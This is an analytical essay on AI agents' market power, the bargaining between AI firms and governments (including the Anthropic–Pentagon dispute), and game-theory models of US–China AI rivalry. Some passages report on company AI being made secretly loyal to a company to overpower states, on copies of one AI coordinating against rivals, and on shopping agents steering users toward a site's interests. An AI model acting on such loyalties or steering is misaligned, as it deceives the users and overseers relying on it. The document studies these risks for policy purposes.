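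A second service that reaches the same customers pushes the fee down. If the first asks for 70, the merchant can leave and sell through the second for 60, and the two undercut each other until the fee is close to the cost of serving her. This happens only if customers use both services or would readily switch between them. If half the customers use only the first service and half use only the second, she has to pay both to reach everyone.

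| Services and customers | Merchant's profit, before fees, if she leaves one service | Most that each service can charge | Most she can pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Two services, and every customer uses both | 100 | About its cost | About the cost of one service |
| Two services, and each customer uses only one | 65 | 35 | 70 |

In 2006 the economist Mark Armstrong called the situation in the last row a competitive bottleneck. The services compete hard for customers, perhaps by giving agents away, and recover the money from merchants, who pass some of this cost on in their prices. People may well settle on one agent that knows their tastes, so the number of competing services is a poor guide to how much merchants will pay.

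The fees known so far are much lower than in the example. According to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI charged merchants on the shopping platform Shopify 4% on purchases completed inside its answer engine. Because the fee is a share of revenue, a shop that makes $20 on a $100 sale would lose $4, a fifth of its profit. A low fee may reflect competition, or the service may still be recruiting merchants. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* describes how earlier online platforms championed openness while they were growing and became more closed once they dominated.

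### Why a few companies might dominate

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expects the companies that already dominate digital markets to dominate agents too. George Colville, who worked on the institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026), sets out the argument in an essay, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026). Colville points out that a few companies already control people's phones, browsers, email and online marketplaces, and can build their own agents into all of them. Google's assistant draws on 29 of the company's other products, and Microsoft's on 18.

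Colville expects a dominant agent company to charge merchants excessive commissions and favour sellers that pay for it. It could also use personal data to help set each customer's price based on what she is likely to pay. He adds that control over people's information and services would bring political power, which matters for the bargaining between AI companies and governments covered in the next section. He accepts that these risks are lower where users can easily change agents.

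Existing platforms can also train agents on records of how their users work, and they can buy or hinder new competitors, as *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) notes. Sharp and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a company with more data builds a better agent, which attracts more users, who supply more data.

France's competition authority published an opinion on AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic control more than 84% of the sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). The opinion is advisory and accuses no company of breaking the law, as PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hold 84%* explains, but it describes how competing chatbots could become a gateway that customers and sellers have to pass through. The figure only partly supports the Open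 Markets Institute, because although the market is concentrated, two of the three leaders are newcomers that did not start out with a phone system or a search engine.

An online essay, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, takes the argument much further. It argues that human companies become inefficient when managers have too much to attend to, but agents can copy themselves, so the fastest-growing company could keep absorbing others until it owned everything worth owning. This reasoning shows that size might stop being a handicap, but not that it would become an advantage, because a small company with equally good agents would be just as efficient. For one company to absorb the rest, size or an early start must bring some further benefit. The essay finds one in industries such as chipmaking, where the cost of entry is enormous.

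### Why agents might spread power instead

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that much of the economy's structure comes from the cost of using markets, which includes finding suppliers, comparing them, agreeing terms and checking that everyone keeps to those terms. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do much of this work at very low cost, hence the phrase "Coasean singularity" in their title. A phone company that profits when customers choose the wrong tariff would earn less if every customer's agent worked out the right one. Uninformative advertising would lose much of its effect, and good products from unknown sellers would be easier to find.

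Software costs almost nothing to copy, so AI agents should also be cheap. Good estate agents and lawyers can charge high fees partly because there are few of them, but a company can run as many copies of a good AI agent as its computing power allows. The OECD says AI also lets small teams do work that once needed a large skilled workforce, which gives new companies a better chance against established ones.

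Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, also give reasons for doubt. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops by making prices easy to compare, but it largely failed to do so. Sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. The gains also depend on whether a customer brings her own agent to a shopping site or uses one that the site provides. The site's agent may work better on that site, but it can steer her towards what the site wants to sell.

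The companies that make the underlying models compete closely. ICLE, a law-and-economics think tank, points to frequent releases and the race for the best performance as signs of intense rivalry. Models are also getting cheaper to run. Sharp and colleagues think this could make agents that are good enough for many tasks widely available, even if the best ones stay ahead.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, limit prices further. In December 2026, the best of them were about three months behind the best closed models. A company that charges too much for a closed model may therefore lose customers to an open model that any cloud provider can offer for little more than the cost of computing.

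A three-month gap between models matters much less for some tasks than for others. An agent that fills in a tax return correctly is just as useful when a better one exists, so cheap models should eventually make such work inexpensive. In a negotiation, though, an agent's result depends on how good the other side's agent is, so customers may keep paying for a three-month lead however good the older models become. Open-weight models also do little by themselves to end a gateway's control over access to customers, because a company that downloads one still has to attract customers and get its agent onto their phones.

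### Conditions that decide the outcome

Switching costs determine how much a merchant would lose by leaving a service. In the gateway example she would keep 30, but if most customers could easily move to another agent that still listed her, she might keep 80, and the service could charge her no more than 20. Researchers could estimate how much merchants keep by following those that leave a service and counting how many of their sales return by other routes. They could also measure how many customers use more than one agent and whether customers can take an agent's record of their preferences to another agent. Easy switching is not enough if people cannot tell that their agent is serving them badly, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's experiment. Independent tests of the prices agents get would help them notice.

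Economies of scale are harder to judge because they differ across the business. Training a leading model is expensive however few users it has, which favours large companies, but others can avoid that expense by using open-weight models. It is unclear how much an agent improves as its supplier gains users. If an agent with 100 million users gets hardly better deals than one with a million, the market has room for many suppliers. If agents keep improving with more users, the feedback loop that Sharp and colleagues describe will favour whoever is ahead.

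Access to data and devices can decide who gains even where switching is easy and small suppliers are efficient. In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish the risk that the owner of an operating system shuts out rival agents from the risk that powerful agents become gatekeepers themselves. They find the European Union's Digital Markets Act surprisingly well suited to agents in the near term. By their account, the act requires the largest operating system owners to let users remove a pre-installed agent unless it is essential, and to give rival agents the same access to a device's functions as their own. A regulator could check compliance by giving the operating system owner's agent and a rival the same jobs on the same phone, such as finding a receipt in the user's email and returning the item, and comparing how often each succeeds.

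## Bargaining between AI companies and governments

The European Union can order a phone company to allow rival AI agents on its phones because the company wants to keep selling phones in Europe. The companies that make the leading AI models are harder to compel because governments increasingly want what they sell. These companies can withhold their newest models, their engineers' help, and security work such as finding flaws in critical software before attackers do. A government can withhold contracts, export licences, chips and permission to build the power supply for a data centre, and it can use legal force, up to taking the company over.

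### How the gains divide

Suppose cooperation between a government and an AI company is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, the company could get 20 from other customers, and the government could get 40 by using an older model. Under Nash's rule, they split the remaining 40 equally, so the company gets 40 and the government 60. If a rival supplier raises the government's outside option to 60, the company gets only 30.

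| Case | Company's outside option | Government's outside option | Company gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government could make do with an older model | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| A rival offers a good substitute | 20 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| A rival offers a substitute, and the government can punish a refusal | 0 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| One company has a lasting lead | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| One company has a lasting lead, but the government can seize it | 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

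In the third row, the government can scare off the company's other customers. If it did, the company would lose 20 and the government would lose 10. The threat is worth making only because the company would lose more. If the government would also lose 20, the company would still get 30.

When one company has a lasting lead, the government has no comparable substitute for its model. An older model may be good enough for tax forms, but it is worth little against an opponent with a better one, so the government's outside option in the table is 10. The company's share rises to 55, even though it has no more customers than before.

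The power to seize the company can give a government the leverage it lacks when the company has no rival. The last row shows a case in which seizure would leave the owners with nothing and give the government 40, because many engineers would resign. The company then does no better than one with a strong competitor. A government has more reason to consider seizure as the company becomes harder to replace.

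### Could a company overpower nations?

Seizure is a useful threat only if the government would win the confrontation. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that it always would. She starts from the premise that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to patch flaws because AI can discover so many of them. Cotra expects auditors to need AI against automated fraud, and armies to need it against other armies' AI.

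Her second premise is that a small lead in time could become a huge lead in capability. The top companies are now within a few months of each other. If AI's capability doubles once a year, a company three months ahead has systems 1.2 times as capable as its rivals'. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead would make its systems about 90 times as capable.

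Cotra argues that with a lead of that size, neither human institutions nor other companies' AI could defend against the leader's systems. If Anthropic held that lead, people might have to rely on its model, Claude, to protect them from Claude. But this does not follow from the size of the lead alone, because a government with inferior AI can still cut the power to a data centre if it acts before its own army and hospitals depend on the systems running there.

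Finally, the company could turn this dependence into power. It might make the AI it sells to the police and army secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or it might sell nothing and use its AI to design weapons that threaten the American military.

An online essay, *Will there be an AI hegemon?*, replies that the leader must also become too strong to stop before its opponents notice the threat, agree on a response and act. Napoleon's France and Imperial Japan expanded quickly, but lost once they slowed down and their enemies had time to combine. On this view, a transition to superintelligence that took ten years would be much less likely to leave one company in charge. A reader objected that copies of one company's AI may coordinate far better than a coalition of different companies' systems, which would help the leader however long the transition took.

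A company also needs factories, mines and machines, which better software alone does not provide. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could come to produce more than everyone else combined. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up, it would have to double its holdings about once a month to overtake the rest. This requirement is a strong objection to the idea that a single company could dominate the economy, but a weaker one to Cotra's argument, because seizing a government takes much less than half the world's capital.

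Another reader thinks that governments are much more likely to fully or partly nationalise the companies and then decide what the AI is trained to value and when to release it. That would prevent a company from overpowering the state, but it would give the head of the executive the tools for the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues fear.

Cotra thinks keeping several companies evenly matched would be hard to arrange, and a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell every model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside party would have to check both. The first rule would keep the government's outside option from collapsing, because no company could hold back its best system, but it would also put dangerous capabilities on sale. A week after Cotra's essay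 appeared, the American government did the opposite and restricted access to two models because it feared misuse.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The disputes of 2026 took place while the government still had several suppliers to choose from. The longest was between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out most of the facts. In July 2025, the department agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

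On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. Lin pointed out that the first threat implies the company is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential. The threats still work reasonably well together as bargaining moves, because a refusal would either lose Anthropic business or be overridden.

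Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from all commercial dealings with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times what the contract was worth. More than a hundred of its business customers contacted it with concerns about the ban.

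Officials' next actions suggest that their alternatives were worse than Hegseth had implied. He required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, his under secretary emailed the company that the two sides were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was already offering for the defence of critical software, at no cost to national security agencies.

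Anthropic also had less power over the military than the department claimed. It cannot monitor, change or switch off a copy of Claude once that copy is running on the department's systems, so it can only withhold the next model.

Announcing the ban during talks put a kind of pressure on Anthropic that the table leaves out. A ban already in force costs the company money every week until it signs, whereas Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky would expect little effect from a threat that only worsened an alternative the company did not plan to take. Anthropic held out, and Lin suspended the ban on 26 March. The government's lawyers later pointed out that the company's valuation had risen, which Lin attributed to her suspension of the ban.

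On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but she left the department free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies, objected that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the ruling gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty such control creates.

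A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took nearly the opposite view of a parallel designation under another law, upholding it by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Because the two cases concern different statutes, the appeals ruling did not overturn Lin's, but the surviving designation still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

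On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither side has given way on the last two restrictions. The government showed it could replace a supplier and make refusal costly, but not that it could force a company with plenty of private customers to agree. If the appeals ruling stands, other contractors may give in sooner, or at least with less public protest. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests they may become warier of publicising disputes with the department, which would deprive them of public pressure as a bargaining tool.

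Employees of rival companies may limit how far the government can play suppliers off against each other. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that wins a contract by accepting terms its engineers dislike may find it harder to keep some of those engineers.

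### Withdrawing models from the market

The government got much quicker results with export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

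Two weeks later, the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. They included a small group of American cybersecurity firms, DW reports, so the first customers to regain access were ones whose work the government relies on. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, the department then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

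Anthropic yielded more here than it had to the Pentagon. It accepted a government role in future releases, and in return it could only resume selling what it had been selling in early June. Delay hurt Anthropic because a new model may be the best available for only a few months. If that period is three months, the 19 days of restrictions took up about a fifth of it.

The courts offered little protection against such a short measure. Lin had suspended the Pentagon's ban 27 days after its announcement, which was quick by legal standards but longer than the whole episode in June. The order also faced few checks inside the government. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to.

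The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI initially did so without an order, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A request is hard to refuse when the government making it can take a model off the market with a letter. But OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns, and its conduct would have looked the same. The Information reported in November that the administration had refused to publish details of the framework, which makes it harder to tell why OpenAI complied.

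### Demands for information and a voluntary accord

Companies know more about their models than governments do, which can help them in a bargain. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that governments may miss both sudden advances and serious weaknesses because companies hold the knowledge. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has been trying to compel companies to share some of it. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation has produced no public settlement. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs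 its models, so the commission has some leverage even if it never proves a violation.

Companies have also accepted outside scrutiny by agreement. On 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies made a concession on audits, and the government accepted promises when it might have sought a law. Each company may find an audit easier to accept when its main competitors face one too.

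Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, it will be hard to know how much the companies have conceded, because an audit against weak standards would do little to constrain them.

The accord also has a commitment problem on the government's side. Signing it gave no protection from other agencies, and within weeks the trade commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A company that expects new government demands whatever it concedes has less reason to concede anything early.

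### Governments without a leading laboratory

Most governments have no leading AI company to regulate, subpoena or seize. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Suppose a deal between a smaller country and a foreign AI company is worth 100. Without the deal, the country would get 10, and the company could earn 60 by using the same computing power for other customers. If they split the gain of 30 equally, the country gets 25 and the company 75. If a good open-weight model raises what the country would get without a deal to 35, its share of the deal rises to 37.5. Once the country has downloaded such a model, nobody can withdraw it, though the country still needs chips to run it.

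Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. Any country thinking of taxing the licence fees it pays to a foreign AI supplier would have to consider that risk. In June 2026, though, Washington cut foreign users off from Fable 5, in a dispute that other governments had no part in and no means of ending.

In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Lindsay Newman of the think tank Chatham House argues that middle powers such as Canada have misjudged who holds power (Newman, 2026). Newman notes that private firms set the pace in AI and that Nvidia's market value falls between the GDPs of Japan and Germany. That comparison is a poor guide to bargaining strength, because market value reflects profits that investors expect over many years, while GDP covers a single year. And a company that can refuse Canada may still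 have to obey the US Commerce Department, so part of what looks like corporate power over middle powers belongs to the American government.

Some smaller countries control things that both the companies and Washington need. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. Forethought notes that no country could replace the whole supply chain without a large short-term loss of output. Other countries hope to gain influence by hosting data centres. A data centre is hard to move once a company has built it, so the host can ask for better terms. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in mining and oil in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. It would probably be weaker in AI, because the chips in a data centre go out of date within a few years, and a company that dislikes the new terms can install the replacements elsewhere.

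## Rivalry among states

Governments put pressure on AI companies partly because they fear falling behind other governments. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper published by the American research organisation RAND, models this fear as a series of games between the United States and China. It starts with a single encounter and adds complications. Most of them worsen the rivalry, but the last can make cooperation worthwhile.

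### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

In the first game, each country chooses once whether to cooperate with the other or sabotage it. Root finds that both choose sabotage, even though growth would be highest if both cooperated. The payoffs below are illustrative and match the results Root describes.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one attacks | Both attack | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
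| One encounter, with sabotage | 4 each | Attacker 5, victim 1 | 2 each | Both attack |
| Decisive weapons | 4 each | Attacker 8, victim −5 | 2 each | Both attack |
| Pre-emptive strikes | 4 each | Attacker 9, victim −8 | −2 each | Both attack |
| Pre-emptive strikes and a shared risk of catastrophe | 4 each | Attacker 3, victim −14 | −8 each | Both cooperate, or both attack |

If China cooperates in the first game, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging it and 4 by cooperating. If China chooses sabotage, the United States gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is better either way, and China faces the same choice. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states choose sabotage and get 2, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

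The second game adds what Root calls "wonder weapons", which a breakthrough in AGI might give to one side. Both countries still choose sabotage, but a treaty now needs a larger penalty for violations. In the first game, a penalty slightly above 1 would make both countries comply. With wonder weapons, the penalty has to exceed 4 before either country would comply, even if it were certain that the other would.

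Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later. A country that sabotages its rival would get 5 once and then 2 a year as the rival retaliates, while steady cooperation brings 4 a year. But Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. A lead that carries over from year to year would have this effect. If one successful act of sabotage left the victim so far behind that the attacker got 4.5 a year despite retaliation, even a very patient country would attack.

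Pre-emptive strikes make the outcome worse. A country that strikes first may destroy its rival's programme, and one that waits may lose its own. Both therefore strike, and each gets −2. Cooperation would now improve each country's payoff by 6, up from 2 without strikes, but neither country can bring about cooperation alone.

Root finally adds risks that both countries bear, such as misuse of AI, its spread to dangerous groups, and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. These risks accumulate, so a 2% chance of catastrophe each year becomes 33% over 20 years. In the last row of the table, any attack lowers each side's payoff by a further 6 in expected damage. The lone attacker then gets 3, less than the 4 from cooperating, so cooperation can last once both countries expect it.

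### How large the shared risk must be

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, calculate how large the shared risk has to be in a simpler race. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of *c*, whoever wins.

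A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16 before *c* is subtracted.

| Shared cost | Both at baseline | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | Faster 66, slower 34 | 50 each |
| 20 | 60 each | Faster 56, slower 24 | 40 each |

At a cost of 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 20, each country wants to accelerate only if the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with this second kind of game, called a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will hunt a hare instead if he expects the others to leave.

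A country's best choice then depends heavily on how much it trusts its rival. With a shared cost of 20, a country does better at the baseline pace only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that its rival will accelerate. With a cost of 80, that threshold rises to 80%. But no cost gives a country reason to slow down once it is sure that its rival is racing, because in this model the first country to accelerate has already caused all the damage. If joining the race added more than 16 to a country's own expected losses, it would do better to slow down even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the extensions of their model, but nobody knows how much danger a second racer adds.

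Countries could build trust by inspecting each other's work, but AI is hard to inspect. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspecting either would expose a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to be recognisable, for example by running on distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts. Inspectors could then see how a country uses AI in its forces, but the games above depend on how fast it is developing AGI, which recognisable hardware would reveal only in part.

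Agreements may also get weaker as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, with smaller returns in the rounds before that. Suppose, in the case with a shared cost of 10, that each round without AGI brings each country 5 if both keep to the baseline, 3 if both accelerate, and 6 to a country that accelerates alone. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 65 and breaking it 62.5. At 80%, breaking it is worth more than keeping it (64.2 against 61.3), because AGI will probably arrive before the other country can retaliate.

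The same urgency may explain why countries invest so fast in a technology they call dangerous. Standard investment theory predicts that an investor facing great uncertainty will wait and learn more. Tan's *The Suicide Region* notes that the United States and China are doing the opposite, and explains this with a game in which each tries to move before the other. A country benefits from waiting only if it expects the opportunity to still be there later.

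### Promises that a rising state cannot make

Pre-emptive war is puzzling because it destroys things the two sides could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that one cause is the same commitment problem an elite faces when it tries to buy off a revolt. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year for 11 years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize and loses 0.5 from the war, so fighting is worth 5.5 − 0.5 = 5 to each state. If they don't fight, they can divide this year's prize as they like, but from next year each gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war at that time.

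If the rival's chance of winning a war will rise to 0.8 after a year, the declining state does better to fight now, because peace can give it at most 3 times the annual prize (all of this year's prize and a fifth of it for ten more years). If the rival's chance will rise only to 0.55, peace can yield up to 5.5 times the annual prize, and the two states can reach a deal. A deal is possible as long as the rival's chance will rise no higher than 0.6.

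Both states would prefer a promise to split the prize evenly for all 11 years, which would give each 5.5. The rising state might sincerely offer this, but after a year it would have a 0.8 chance of winning and could expect to get four fifths of the prize if it demanded them. The declining state therefore has no reason to believe the offer.

Spreading the same rise to 0.8 evenly over ten years would keep the peace. After the first year, the rival's chance of winning would be only 0.53. The declining state could then get 4.2 by fighting, so the rival would have to leave it at least that much. If the declining state also received all of the first year's prize, peace would give it at least 5.2, more than the 5 it would get by fighting now. An AI advantage that takes a decade to reach armies and factories is therefore less likely to cause war than one of the same size that arrives in a year.

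Peace also holds if war is costly enough. When the rival's odds rise to 0.8, a war that cost the declining state 2.5 or more would not be worth starting, and a nuclear war would cost far more. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not change this. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within.

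A government might still attack if it believed otherwise. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that what leaders believe and expect matters, whatever the technology can do. A state whose rival's odds are about to rise to 0.55 will start an unnecessary war if it thinks they are about to rise to 0.8.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, two other contributors, disagree about whether a faster race would make such a war more likely. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a quick, open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because countries and companies in a hurry neglect safety and security. The arithmetic above partly supports both views, since a short, open race reduces the risk of war over an imagined shift in power but makes any real shift happen faster.

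### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In Root's first game, both countries carry out sabotage and both are worse off. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could instead keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, no state would try to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), because it would know that its rivals would stop it. The rivals might secretly spoil a model's training or, at the extreme, physically damage data centres.

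Whether the threat works depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a bid for superintelligence is worth 10 to a country if it succeeds and −2 if a rival sabotages it, while holding back is worth 4. The country holds back only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 50%.

The rival must also be willing to act. If it would lose 10 under foreign domination, a sabotage attempt that works half the time saves it 5 on average. If the attempt might start a war in which the rival would lose 40, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 12.5%. A rival that expects domination to ruin it will accept a much greater risk of war than one that expects only to be poorer, so deterrence depends partly on how bad each side thinks coming second would be.

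*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims that critics have confused. The first is a prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence on its own, because China would use sabotage to avoid losing its power and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The second is a recommendation that people try to get both countries to advance slowly under this threat, because that is the safest likely path. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both claims, but someone could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, for instance because a peace that relies on constant readiness to attack might fail by accident.

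Michael Mazarr of RAND rejects the prediction in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. He would rely instead on restraint, mutual assurances and resilience. Sabotage also has to do more than delay the other side, because an attack that sets a project back by six months has to be repeated every six months against a target that is learning to protect itself.

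Protecting data centres from attack removes one cause of war, but it also removes the restraint that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on. In the example, if hardening cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 60% to 30%, the country no longer has reason to hold back. Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects: make them likely to fail, by hardening or hiding data centres; threaten retaliation, which works badly if nobody can tell who was responsible; or offer rewards for restraint, such as shared technology. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and advises the United States neither to concentrate on winning the race nor to try to slow it.

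### Inventing AI or using it widely

All these games assume that getting to AGI first brings a large advantage. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, have changed the ranking of states mainly through how widely each country adopted them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States rose further by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its industries. The country had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them.

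A country with less capable AI can gain more output than its rival if more of its firms use it. If one country's AI makes a firm 50% more productive but only a fifth of its firms use it, output rises by about 10%. If a rival's AI makes a firm only 40% more productive but three fifths of its firms use it, output rises by 24%.

The countries that develop leading AI models are not always the ones that use AI most. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans used AI tools in the second half of 2025, which ranked the United States 24th in the world. The figures were 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. The estimate for China was lower than the American one, but Microsoft has less complete data on Chinese use because people there mostly rely on domestic services. These figures count users, not how much work they delegate to AI, and even very high adoption would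 not make a country as small as Singapore a superpower. The figures are therefore better evidence that having leading laboratories doesn't guarantee widespread use than evidence of who will gain power. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models and China on using them widely.

If Ding is right, the race should also be less fierce. A country that comes second but adopts AI well gets most of the benefit, so *B* is closer to *A*. In the earlier example, raising *B* from 20 to 80 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 16 to 4. A shared loss of 10 is then enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both countries can stay at the baseline pace.

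CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. The AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The routes to power that CNAS describes include faster growth and greater influence over the world's information.

Decisive weapons are the main exception to the adoption view. A government could use AI to find a way to disable an enemy's forces even if its factories and hospitals had not adopted AI. AI agents might also speed up adoption by doing work that once required a generation of trained engineers. Past technologies took decades to spread partly because people had to learn to use them, so Ding's historical pattern is a weaker guide if agents can install, adapt and operate new systems themselves.

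### What competition does to citizens

Rivalry can also make states treat their own citizens worse, as MacInnes argued at the first post-AGI workshop in work with Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe. According to Schaeffer, who heard the talk, the argument is that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes. Over time, competition selects some institutions and eliminates others, so a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare. Schaeffer could not decide whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The individual steps are hard to deny, but the conclusion also requires that competition be fierce and that treating citizens well make a state weaker.

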